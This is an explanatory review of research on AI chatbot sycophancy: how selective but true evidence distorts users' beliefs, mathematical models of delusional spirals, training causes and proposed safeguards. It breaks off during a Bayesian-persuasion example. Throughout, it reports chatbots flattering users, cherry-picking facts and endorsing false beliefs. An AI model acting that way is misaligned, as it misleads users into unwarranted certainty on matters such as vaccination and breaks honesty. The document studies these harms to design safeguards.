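# Individual-level and population-level safeguards against the distortion of beliefs by AI

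## What selective agreement does to beliefs, and which safeguards are proposed

AI chatbots tend to agree with their users, and this can mislead a user even when every statement in the reply is true. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she is having doubts about the flu shot. That day's news includes a new study that found no link between vaccines and autism, and a report of a child who had a severe allergic reaction after this year's shot. If the chatbot mentions only the allergic reaction, its reply is accurate, but she becomes more worried than the day's news gives her reason to be. The example comes from Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, uses a mathematical model of such conversations to explain delusional spirals, in which user and chatbot reinforce each other over a long exchange until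 the user is sure of something false. One support group has documented almost 300 cases of such spirals.

### Sycophancy, selective evidence and belief distortion

Sycophancy is a system's tendency to favour replies that agree with or validate the user, whether or not agreement is warranted. Researchers use the word for several things, and Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) call it a fragmented construct in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists some of the behaviours that studies have counted as sycophancy: agreeing with false claims, endorsing what a user did in a personal quarrel, supporting the user's politics, and failing to question how the user frames a situation. Some researchers count only unwarranted agreement, since there is nothing wrong with confirming a true claim.

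Selective evidence is true information chosen because it supports what the user already thinks. Cherry-picking is similar, and *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) defines it as presenting only the facts that favour one narrative while omitting readily available contrary information. Belief distortion is a change in what someone believes, or how confidently, that the available evidence as a whole does not justify. A person's beliefs can therefore be distorted even if she has accepted no false statement. A sycophantic reply may not distort the user's beliefs if the user ignores it or was already right.

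Sycophancy differs from hallucination, in which a model presents something false as fact. The two can occur together, as when a chatbot invents a study to please a worried parent. But *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) attributes the harm of sycophancy to the selection of the data that people see. Every statement in the flu-shot reply, for example, is accurate.

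Deliberate persuasion, unlike selective agreement, aims at a particular belief. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers instructed an AI to persuade people of one side of a question. The chatbot that Chandra and colleagues model has no assigned side. It validates whatever the user has just expressed, and any firm conviction develops through the exchange. Persuasion pushes everyone the same way, while sycophancy pushes doubters towards doubt and believers towards belief. Researchers therefore often compare pairs of groups with opposite leanings to see whether a conversation leaves them further apart (divergence) or closer together (convergence).

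### How far a piece of evidence should move a belief

To call a belief distorted, one needs a standard for how much it should have moved. Most models in this field take Bayes' rule as that standard. A person starts with a prior, the probability she gives a claim before the new evidence. The likelihood is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, and she compares it with the probability of seeing the same evidence if the claim is false. The result is her posterior, the updated probability. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it:

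posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood if true ÷ likelihood if false)

Suppose the user gives "vaccines are dangerous" a prior of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. In the simulations of Chandra and colleagues, a news item pointing to danger has a probability of 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe. These numbers are illustrative and make each item weak evidence. The report about the child multiplies the odds by 3/2, which gives 3 to 2, or 60%. The study that found no link would multiply them by 2/3, so if she saw both items, she should still be at 50%. Omitting the study leaves her estimate ten percentage points too high. Twelve alarming items in a row, with nothing on the other side, would take her past 99%.

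This calculation assumes that the chatbot picked its item without regard to her opinion. A naive user makes that assumption. An informed user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how much. Suppose she knows that it looks at two items and, since she voiced doubt, shows her an alarming one if there is one. At least one of two items is alarming with probability 21/25 if vaccines are dangerous and 16/25 if they are safe. The odds then move only to 21 to 16, or about 57%. That is better than the naive user's 60%, but she still does not see the study the chatbot left out.

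### Why chatbots agree

Chatbots' tendency to agree with users is usually attributed to training on human approval. People compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Further training then makes the chatbot more likely to give replies that the reward model scores highly. If the people comparing replies tend to prefer those that side with the writer of the message, the reward model learns that preference. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse the effect in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each reply by *e*^(β*r*), where *r* is the reply's reward and β is how strongly training favours higher rewards, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Agreement with a false belief becomes more common exactly when agreeing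 replies have a larger average multiplier than correcting ones. If a model endorses a user's mistake in 20% of its replies and the average multiplier is twice as large for endorsements as for corrections, the share rises to a third.

They also tested real reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, scoring 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Picking the top-scoring reply from a larger number of candidates made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the rest. OpenAI blamed short-term approval signals when it withdrew an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o in April 2025.

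Human preference data favors agreeable replies only slightly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public datasets of human comparisons between replies. The preferred reply was the more agreeable one more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but ties were the most common result. Much of this difference came from messages where agreement was appropriate. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap in one dataset was 23.4 points.

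The habit can also arise before approval training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at each stage of training. After instruction tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), however, finds that the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubles at the preference stage in OLMo 3, one of the same models, although an AI judge rather than people supplied part of the preference data.

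Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain part of the disagreement by separating two behaviours. Every base model they tested, trained only to continue text, already gave weight to an answer suggested in the question. Dropping a correct answer because the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every later version. Yang and colleagues, however, found that base models gave way to rebuttals more often than finished models did. The two teams presented the objections differently, and base models are difficult to test in conversation. Approval training can strengthen the tendency to agree, but it probably does not create all of it.

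Sycophancy may come from models giving too much weight to whatever claims appear in the conversation, including the user's, rather than from a wish to please. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) found that models also adopt wrong answers attributed to experts, textbooks or lookup tools, and do so more readily than when the user suggests them. It made little difference whether models were told that the user or only a private grader would see their answers.

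### How common sycophancy is

Published rates range from below 1% to nearly 80%, largely because the studies count different things. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models 3,298 prepared messages containing doubtful claims and counted the replies that failed to challenge a claim when they should have. This rate ranged from 0.18% for the best model to 47.88% for the worst. Placing a short profile of the user just before the message raised the rate by about seven percentage points on average.

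In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested judgements of conduct by giving eleven AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had voted that the poster was in the wrong. In 51% of cases on average, the models' responses said the poster was not in the wrong. These models are now more than a year old.

Sycophancy rates in ordinary use look lower. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 real conversations in which people asked what they should do. An automatic classifier checked for sycophancy by assessing whether Claude pushed back, held its position under challenge, kept praise proportionate and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic was evaluating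 its own product with its own model, and staff checked only a small subset by hand.

In tests by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. The suggestion was correct for half of the questions, so these figures measure how readily the models followed it, not how often they were wrong. Anthropic reported that sycophancy in Sonnet 5 had "markedly improved" over its predecessor. The two findings are compatible because Anthropic was comparing two of its own models using other measures.

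*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) measured which considerations chatbots include in their replies. People facing one of 30 decisions, such as how to invest or how much to give away, first stated which way they leaned and then talked to a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the person's leaning than one that opposed it. The researchers then sent standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, and every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations on average. They found no upward trend since 2024. This is the best available evidence that chatbots normally select evidence that favors the user's leaning, although the study counted arguments of all kinds, not only facts. This does not show that the advice distorts decisions, because in the same experiment people with opposite leanings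 ended up closer together if they had talked to the chatbot than if they had not.

### Safeguards by where they act

One question sorts the proposed safeguards: does the measure change which evidence reaches the user, or how she weighs it?

| Where it acts | Measures | Which evidence reaches the user | How the user weighs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reply (individual level) | Factual-only rule | Falsehoods drop out; the choice among truths stays free | No direct change |
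| Single user (individual level) | Warning, disclosure | No direct change | Less weight, if she applies the warning |
| Conversation (interaction level) | Rules for choosing evidence, monitoring of turns | Omitted facts come in | Can change, if monitoring prompts a second look |
| All users (population level) | Defaults, audits, shared sources, law | Depends on what they require | Depends on what they require |

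A factual-only rule might require the chatbot to look up and cite documents. A chatbot that follows the rule but still picks the true fact that best supports the user's view is a factual sycophant. The rule would change nothing in the flu-shot exchange, because the report about the child was true.

The persuasion experiments used a general and a specific warning. The general one said that language models may present information "in a biased or selective way". The specific one also said which side the AI had been instructed to argue. A specific warning about sycophancy is harder to write because sycophancy has no fixed side. The warning would have to tell each user that the AI is biased towards her own opinion.

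Interaction-level safeguards change how the system chooses evidence or how a conversation runs over many turns. A developer could have the system select facts before it considers the user's opinion, or give the strongest piece of evidence on each side. The flu-shot user would then read about both the study and the child, and could stay at 50%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that systems might withhold a stored user profile when a question calls for factual correction. Monitoring is meant to catch faults that develop later in a conversation. In Anthropic's data, sycophancy appeared in 18% of conversations in which users pushed back and in 9% of the others. Checking only the opening reply could miss that difference.

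A safeguard is population-level if it changes conditions for all users at once, or if its designers judge it by its effect on the whole distribution of beliefs. Shared sources would give people of every leaning some of the same facts. Audits can examine effects that aren't visible in any single transcript. For example, Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* lists questions for companies, including what they have done to assess the effect on the general population's behaviour and decisions. A law can mandate any kind of measure, including a warning, but a warning's effect still depends on how each reader takes it.

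Defaults, the behaviour a developer builds in for everyone, affect the most people, but they have two problems. First, false endorsements are hard to detect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derive a correction that reduces the reward whenever a reply endorses a user's false belief, by just enough to keep training from making such endorsements more common. The correction needs a program that can recognise endorsement, and they point out that selective framing is hard to tell from neutrality. Second, when Shapira, Cheng and Orgad instructed models to defer less to the user, the models also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. Opus 5, the model that seldom followed the user, adopted a credible source's answer only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

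## Mathematical models of a chatbot that tells only the truth

In the flu-shot example, a single choice of which true fact to share moved the user's estimate by ten percentage points. Mathematical models can show whether the effects of many such choices in a row would cancel out or accumulate until the user is certain of something false.

### The model and its results

The model that Chandra and colleagues built concerns one yes-or-no fact, H, such as whether vaccines are safe. H = 1 means that they are safe, and this is the truth in every simulation. Neither the user nor the chatbot knows that. They talk in rounds, and each round has four steps:

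1. The user states an opinion about H. She draws it at random in proportion to her belief, so a user who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so in 70% of rounds and voices the opposite view in the other 30%.
2. The chatbot privately draws *k* new pieces of evidence. Each one points to the truth with probability 3/5 and to the falsehood with probability 2/5, independently of the others.
3. The chatbot chooses a reply. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it picks the reply that will most increase the user's belief in the opinion she has just stated. Otherwise it picks one of the *k* pieces at random and reports it accurately.
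4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

A naive user assumes that each reply was picked at random, so each one multiplies her odds in favour of the side it supports by 3/2.

In the simulations, the user starts with 50% confidence in the falsehood, the chatbot draws two pieces of evidence per round (*k* = 2), and the conversation lasts 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic" spiral if the user ever reached 99% confidence in the falsehood. To reach that level, the user must receive twelve more replies supporting the falsehood than supporting the truth.

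The first model has a chatbot that may invent evidence. When π is 0 it never does, and the very few users who spiral are those who happen to meet a long run of misleading evidence. The rate is significantly higher at π = 0.1 and reaches half of all users at π = 1, where the replies contain no information about the world and users become certain of whichever view they happened to voice early on. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, re-ran the model with conversations half as long and found nearly the same rates, with 44.5% of naive users spiralling at π = 0.8 and 50.6% at π = 1.

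Invented evidence can mislead people without any sycophancy, so Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that makes up evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion. This chatbot also caused spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic one at every value of π above zero. The difference is due to feedback, because a sycophantic reply makes the user more likely to voice the same view in the next round, and the chatbot then supports that view again.

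The factual sycophant can report only evidence it has drawn. It caused fewer spirals than either of the chatbots that invent evidence, but the rate still rose with π and was significantly above the impartial chatbot's even at π = 0.1. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* describes the rates in the paper's chart as rising "much more gradually" than for the chatbot that invents evidence. The headline refers to a formal proof, but these results come from simulations. How much the restriction to drawn evidence reduces spirals in this model depends on a setting that the simulations held fixed.

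### How the number of available facts changes the result

The setting *k* is the number of true facts the chatbot can choose from in each round. Chandra and colleagues set it to two for convenience and report that their qualitative results do not depend strongly on the settings. They do not calculate how the size of *k* affects the user, but a reader can do so by hand from their other settings.

Take a factual chatbot that is always sycophantic (π = 1) and has two facts to choose from. If the user voices the false view, the chatbot can support her unless both facts point to the truth, which happens with probability 3/5 × 3/5 = 0.36. She therefore gets a fact supporting the falsehood 64% of the time. If she voices the true view, she gets a fact supporting the truth 84% of the time, because true views have more evidence on their side. Let *p* be her current belief in the truth, which is also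 the chance that she voices it. Then

chance that the reply supports the truth = 0.84*p* + 0.36(1 − *p*) = 0.36 + 0.48*p*

This exceeds one half when *p* is above about 29%. A user above that threshold drifts towards the truth on average, even though the chatbot always tries to agree with her. Below it, she voices the false view so often that most replies support the falsehood, and each of these makes the next more likely to do the same. A user who starts at 50% can fall below 29% through bad luck, after three replies in a row that support the falsehood.

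With ten facts to choose from, the chatbot can support a false view 99.4% of the time, and the tipping point moves to almost exactly 50%. The factual sycophant then behaves almost like the chatbot that invents evidence, because it can nearly always find a true fact that serves the same purpose. The table shows the same hand calculation for other values of *k*. The figures in the last column are for an unlimited number of rounds, so a simulation that stops after 100 would give somewhat lower ones.

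| True facts to choose from (*k*) | Chance of finding one that supports a false view | Tipping point when π = 1 | Value of π below which drift always favours the truth | Users starting at 50% who ever become 99% sure of the falsehood when π = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | none | none needed | 0.8% |
| 2 | 64% | 29% | 0.42 | 15% |
| 3 | 78% | 39% | 0.26 | 27% |
| 5 | 92% | 46% | 0.19 | 40% |
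| 10 | 99.4% | 50% | 0.17 | 49% |

A factual-only rule works perfectly when only one fact is available, because the chatbot has no choice of what to present, but its protection weakens quickly as the number of available facts grows. The rule would protect people much better on a narrow question with two relevant studies than on vaccines, which have been in the news for decades. A chatbot with a search tool could find far more than ten true items on either side of that debate. The simulations therefore probably overstate how well the rule would work on the widely discussed subjects that people worry about most.

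The table's fourth column covers chatbots that are only sometimes sycophantic. With two facts and π below about 0.42, replies favour the truth on average, however much the user has come to doubt it. If the conversation went on long enough, every user would end up believing the truth, and any certainty about the falsehood would be temporary. It could still last a long time. At π = 0.4, about 5% of users become 99% sure of the falsehood at some point, and while they are that sure, replies for the truth outnumber the others by only about one in every 90 rounds. A person could cancel a vaccination long before coming to believe the truth again. The count of catastrophic spirals includes both temporary and permanent cases, which is one reason it rises even at low values of π.

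Nobody has measured π for the selection of facts. Chandra and colleagues suggest 50–70% for leading models, but that figure comes from a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues of sycophantic answers to medical and mathematical questions. The transcripts that Conlon and Schwardmann collected give a better basis for estimating it. Their chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. If each argument counts as one piece of evidence and equal numbers of users voice each view, that imbalance corresponds to a π of about 0.5 with two facts or about 0.24 with ten, and the tipping points are 8% and 18% respectively. Most users would then drift towards the truth from either side, and people with opposite leanings would end up closer together. The model can therefore accommodate the convergence that Conlon and Schwardmann observed, although the match is rough because not all arguments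 are factual and some carry more weight than others.

### Evidence drawn from the user's own hypothesis

Batista and Griffiths use algebra to reach a more general result. Their user considers any number of hypotheses and gives each hypothesis *h* a probability *p*(*h*). She picks one, *h*\*, with probability *p*(*h*\*) and tells it to the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would ignore *h*\* and return evidence from the real world, and over many rounds she would settle on the hypothesis that best predicts that evidence. The sycophantic chatbot instead returns evidence *d* of the kind she would expect if *h*\* were true. She mistakes it for evidence from the real world and updates by Bayes' rule.

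To find the average effect of one round, they multiply her updated belief in *h* by the chance of each possible piece of evidence, and add up the results:

average updated belief = Σ over *d* of [*p*(*d*|*h*) *p*(*h*) ÷ Σ over *h*′ of *p*(*d*|*h*′) *p*(*h*′)] × [Σ over *h*\* of *p*(*d*|*h*\*) *p*(*h*\*)]

The first bracket is Bayes' rule. The second is the chance that the chatbot returns *d*, averaged over the hypotheses she might name. That chance equals the denominator in the first bracket, because she names hypotheses in proportion to her beliefs. The two cancel, which leaves *p*(*h*) multiplied by the sum of *p*(*d*|*h*) over all possible evidence. That sum is 1, so the average updated belief is *p*(*h*), the same as before.

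With the evidence weights used above, a user who is 80% sure of the truth has a 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% chance of getting a reply that supports it. Such a reply raises her confidence to 85.7%, and the opposite reply lowers it to 72.7%. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is still 80%. The same holds in every later round, so a large group of such users would on average learn nothing however long they talked.

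Each individual, however, becomes more certain. Every reply moves her belief up or down, and over many rounds it approaches 0% or 100%. Since the group's average belief cannot change, the share of users who end up certain of a falsehood must equal the probability they gave to falsehoods at the start. If everyone begins 80% sure of the truth, 80% end up certain of it and 20% end up certain of something false, so a survey of average opinion would show no change. The users' initial uncertainty was reasonable, and the evidence did not justify the certainty that replaced it.

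The cancellation also explains why a naive user does not notice the bias. Each reply is as likely as she would have predicted, so the replies alone give her no reason for suspicion. To detect the bias, she would have to compare each reply with what she had said just before it, as an informed user does.

Such a chatbot does not always need to lie. In the number-sequence task that Batista and Griffiths used to test their theory, many sequences that follow the true rule also fit a mistaken one. But where little true evidence fits a false hypothesis, a requirement to state only facts would force the chatbot to depart from the pattern in the derivation, just as it restricts the sycophant when *k* is small.

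The factual sycophant that Chandra and colleagues model is also more one-sided than Batista and Griffiths' chatbot when it has plenty of facts. If a user voices a false view, Batista and Griffiths' chatbot still gives her evidence for the truth 40% of the time in the example above, because that is how often such evidence would turn up if she were right. A factual sycophant with ten facts almost never does. Users are therefore more likely to become certain of the view they already favour, so the sycophant is safer for those who lean towards the truth. Of users who start 69% sure of the truth, the derivation implies that 31% end up certain of the falsehood with Batista and Griffiths' chatbot, compared with about 10% with the ten-fact sycophant. Of those who start 31% sure, the figures are 69% and 90%.

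### Belief as a feedback loop

Neither of these models gives the user any tendency to cool down between replies. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, add one, using equations that physicists apply to systems with feedback. They describe the user's belief by its log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. Call this *x*. It is zero when she is undecided, positive when she favours the delusional view and negative when she favours the objective one. Without a chatbot, she moves towards delusion at a rate *r*₁ and away from it at a rate *r*₂. The chatbot adds a push proportional to her current belief:

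d*x*/d*t* = *ax* − *r*₂(1 + *e*^*x*) + *r*₁(1 + *e*^(−*x*))

The feedback gain, *a*, is how strongly the chatbot echoes the user multiplied by how strongly she responds to flattery. If either is zero, this part of the loop disappears.

If *r*₁ = *r*₂ = *r* and *x* is close to zero, the equation simplifies to roughly d*x*/d*t* = (*a* − 2*r*)*x*. When *a* is less than 2*r*, any small leaning fades and the user becomes undecided again. When *a* is greater than 2*r*, a small leaning grows until she settles at one of two stable beliefs, one on each side. For example, if *r* = 0.5, the threshold is *a* = 1, and at *a* = 2 she settles at about 90% confidence in one view or the other. She doesn't become completely certain, because her tendency to return grows faster than the chatbot's push. A small increase in sycophancy can therefore have a large effect if it crosses the threshold and little effect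 if it doesn't.

Ghosh and colleagues then let the chatbot cite sources. This adds random noise and a term −*wμ* to the equation, where *w* is the weight the user gives to cited sources and *μ* is how strongly those sources favour the objective view on average. If *μ* is positive and large enough, the sources can bring a user out of a delusion. But a factual sycophant chooses sources that support what the user already believes. The paper represents this by setting *μ* = −*bx*, where *b* measures how strongly the chatbot selects sources in this way. The term −*wμ* becomes +*wbx*, which has the same form as the original feedback, *ax*, so the total gain becomes *a* + *wb* and the threshold becomes *a* + *wb* = 2*r*.

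In this model, the effect of cherry-picked truths therefore adds to that of flattery. The new threshold implies that a user who is immune to flattery (*a* = 0) can still be caught if *wb* exceeds 2*r*. It also implies that the more a user trusts citations, the more cherry-picked ones affect her, whereas the same trust would help her if the chatbot chose its sources fairly.

To counter this, Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking that sources are authentic. This would expose an invented study, but a factual sycophant cites real sources. Their method for detecting sycophancy is better suited to the problem. A user starts several separate conversations while nearly undecided, leans slightly one way or the other, and sees whether the chatbot supplies conflicting evidence.

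The researchers chose the values of *a*, *b* and *r* rather than estimating them from people, so the model cannot predict how many users would cross the threshold. The model also lets the chatbot find stronger and stronger true evidence as the user becomes more extreme. In the model of Chandra and colleagues, the supply of facts limits how strong this evidence can become.

### What changes when the assumptions change

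Chandra and colleagues argue that if even an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, it should be no surprise if people are too, and they call their results an upper bound on how robust people can be. That claim is too strong for the naive user, who reasons perfectly but falsely assumes that the chatbot is impartial. Someone who reasons less well, but who gives chatbots little credence or soon forgets their answers, could be harder to mislead. The Decoder also points out that the model reduces complex beliefs to a binary question. Several of the model's assumptions affect the result, and not all in the same direction.

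**A yes-or-no fact.** Many questions that people bring to chatbots concern an amount, such as how much to invest, and a biased answer to these can still be informative. Suppose the right figure is 50, one user thinks it is 20 and another thinks it is 80. A chatbot that shifts its answer ten points towards each user's view would tell them 40 and 60. If both accept what they are told, the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 20, even though neither has corrected for the bias. To explain their results, Conlon and Schwardmann propose a model of this general kind, in which users who expect the bias can subtract it and keep the information. The yes-or-no model lacks two features of this example: the chatbot has something close to the right answer, and it can give an answer between the user's view and the truth. That model better fits questions such as whether vaccines are dangerous or whether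 a conspiracy exists.

**No outside sources.** The simulated user learns only from the chatbot. Impartial evidence from elsewhere would pull her towards the truth. By the same hand calculation as before, when *k* = 2, three outside items for every two replies would keep her beliefs drifting towards the truth even if the chatbot were always sycophantic. With ten facts, it would take about five outside items per reply. But outside evidence is not always impartial. Batista and Griffiths cite research showing that people often type search terms that reflect what they already believe, such as "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects".

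Checking the chatbot's answers is also different from looking for more evidence. If the flu-shot user looked up the report of the allergic reaction, she would find that it was true and might trust the chatbot more. She would learn about the missing study only by searching more widely.

Users who mainly check answers that surprise them may give a company a reason to make its AI sycophantic. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, model a company that wants its AI to look as reliable as advertised, with users who do not know how reliable it is in their field. If users check all answers at the same rate, the company does best with exaggerated answers, which move away from what the user believes. If they check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, every optimal policy is sycophantic for at least some answers, even though agreement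 does not itself benefit the company.

The simulations include no forgetting, so a reply from the first round counts as much in round 100 as it did at the start. By contrast, *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), which models the chance that a message in a chat log endorses a delusion, lets the influence of earlier messages fade at a rate estimated from the data. It estimates separate rates for the chatbot's influence on the person, the person's influence on the chatbot, and each one's influence on their own later messages.

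Fading would make a large difference to the naive user. Suppose her starting belief is 50% and every piece of evidence loses a fixed share of its weight each round. If a piece loses half its weight in less than about seven and a half rounds, she can never reach 99% confidence, even if every reply supports the falsehood, because her confidence levels off as old evidence fades as quickly as new evidence arrives. However, people may forget the evidence and still remember the conclusion. The separate rate for a person's influence on their own later messages allows for this, since someone who keeps repeating a belief may need little further support from the chatbot.

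The user is also assumed to treat each reply as new, independent evidence. In a real conversation of 100 turns, the chatbot would probably return to the same few studies and arguments. An ideal reasoner would give a repeated fact no extra weight, so on a narrow topic her confidence would stop growing once the chatbot ran out of new evidence. Real users might not notice that two articles describe the same study, and so count it twice.

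The model draws the user's stated opinion at random according to her beliefs. A user who is 70% sure of the truth voices the false view in 30% of rounds, so the chatbot regularly has occasion to support either side. People may be more consistent. If users always stated the view they thought more likely, and tossed a coin when undecided, the tipping point with two facts would move from 29% to 50%, and the share of users who ever became 99% sure of the falsehood would rise from 15% to about 27%. Asking a neutral question would have the opposite effect, because the chatbot in this model selects evidence to match a stated opinion and would have none to match.

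## Mathematical models of a user who has been warned

The naive user's one mistake is to trust that the chatbot is impartial. A warning could correct this, so Chandra and colleagues also modelled an informed user, who suspects sycophancy from the start. Two real cases gave them reason to doubt that suspicion is enough to protect a user. Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks believed he had made a mathematical discovery. Chat transcripts show that both men came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral into delusion.

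### How the informed user reasons

Chandra and colleagues define the informed user through a hierarchy of four levels, each of which reasons about the one below:

- Level 0 is the impartial chatbot.
- Level 1 is the naive user, who interprets every reply as if it came from level 0.
- Level 2 is the sycophantic chatbot, which chooses its replies to validate a level-1 user.
- Level 3 is the informed user, who interprets every reply as if it came from level 2.

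The informed user knows how the chatbot chooses its replies, but she doesn't know the sycophancy rate, π. She starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so her first estimate is 50%. After each reply, she jointly updates her beliefs about the vaccines and the chatbot.

Suppose she voices doubt about vaccines, and a factual chatbot with two facts to choose from replies with an alarming one. The probability of an alarming reply is 0.6 + 0.24π if vaccines are dangerous and 0.4 + 0.24π if they are safe, which average to 72% and 52% over all values of π. Her belief that vaccines are dangerous therefore rises from 50% to about 58% (72 / (72 + 52)), and her estimate of π rises from 50% to 53%. A naive user's belief would have risen to 60%, and she would have learned nothing about the chatbot.

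### What the simulations found

Informed users spiralled much less often than naive users at every value of π. On average, they also learned roughly how sycophantic their chatbot was. They discounted what it told them and stayed near 50% if it invented evidence most of the time, but usually came to believe the truth if it rarely did so.

Some informed users still became 99% sure of the falsehood. With the chatbot that could invent evidence, this happened significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot for values of π from 0.1 to 0.5. The rate declined from 0.6 upwards because users quickly noticed how often the chatbot agreed with them. With the factual sycophant, the rate kept rising with π and was significantly above the impartial rate from 0.2 upwards. The factual sycophant caused more spirals among informed users than the chatbot that could invent evidence, the reverse of the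 result for naive users.

Chandra and colleagues suggest that sycophancy is harder to detect statistically when a chatbot selects facts than when it invents them. Their settings allow a rough check. An undecided user voices each view half the time, and an impartial chatbot's replies support the view she voices in 50% of rounds. A fully sycophantic chatbot supports it in 100% of rounds if it can invent evidence, but in only 74% if it must choose between two true facts, because sometimes neither fact supports her.

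Restricting a chatbot to facts also makes each supportive reply more persuasive and less suspicious. In the example above, one alarming fact from the factual chatbot brought the user's belief to 58%. If the chatbot might have invented the fact, the same reply would bring her belief only to 53%, and would raise her estimate of π to 56%.

The user's own behaviour makes detection harder as the conversation goes on. The clearest sign of sycophancy is that the chatbot changes sides when she does, but the surer she becomes, the less often she voices the other view. If she only ever voices doubt, 64% of the factual chatbot's replies will be alarming when vaccines are safe and it is always sycophantic, compared with 60% when vaccines are dangerous and it is impartial. Over 100 rounds, she could hardly tell those two situations apart.

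### A limit on how often an informed user can be misled

Chandra and colleagues estimate these rates only by simulation, but an upper limit follows from their assumptions in a few steps.

Suppose that vaccines are safe and that the user starts at even odds. Consider every possible series of replies that would bring her to 99% confidence that vaccines are dangerous. By Bayes' rule, each of these series must be at least 99 times as probable if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe. If vaccines are dangerous, the probabilities of all these series add up to no more than 1. If vaccines are safe, they can therefore add up to no more than 1/99:

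chance of ever reaching 99% confidence in the falsehood ≤ 1/99, or about 1%

This chance is an average over the possible values of π, weighted by how likely the user initially considers each one. The limit applies to conversations of any length and any number of available facts, whether or not the chatbot invents evidence. It holds only if the user has a correct model of how the chatbot behaves.

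The rate can exceed 1/99 at some values of π, as long as it is lower at others. For example, the factual sycophant's rate rises with π and could average up to about 2% over the upper half of the range. If the user knew π exactly, the limit would hold at that value too, so any excess is due to her uncertainty about how sycophantic the chatbot is.

With the same settings, even an impartial chatbot misleads about 0.8% of the users who trust it. An informed user's average risk from a sycophantic chatbot is at most about a quarter of a percentage point higher.

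This limits what the model shows about rational people. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* puts the result under the heading "Even a perfectly rational person can be driven to delusion". The heading is true, but the alarming rates, up to half of all users, apply to naive users. An informed ideal reasoner becomes sure of a falsehood only about as often as her stated confidence implies. The model gives more support to accurate warnings than the paper's title suggests.

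Chandra and colleagues reply that small risks matter at scale, and they quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". A quarter of a percentage point would be 2.5 million people. This is a good reason to reduce sycophancy as well as warn about it, though the figure assumes that everyone has a long conversation about a question they are undecided on. The limit falls as the user's prior odds fall. If a belief is false and outlandish, and she initially gives it a probability of 1%, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of it is at most one in 9,801. Among a billion such users, that would be at most about 100,000 people.

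People also act when they are less than 99% confident. If the user would cancel her flu shot at 75% confidence, or odds of 3 to 1, the limit is one in three. But about 30% of users would reach that point at some time on impartial evidence alone, so most of this risk comes from the weakness of the evidence.

### Persuading a judge who knows the method

Chandra and colleagues compare their result to a well-known one in economics, from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). In that paper's example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible and a judge wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, and the law requires him to report the full outcome.

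The judge would acquit everyone if there were no investigation, and would convict 30 of every 100 defendants if the investigation always revealed the truth. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, so the judge convicts all 60, half of them wrongly. Convicting is still a reasonable response to the findings, even though she knows the prosecutor designed the investigation to get more convictions.

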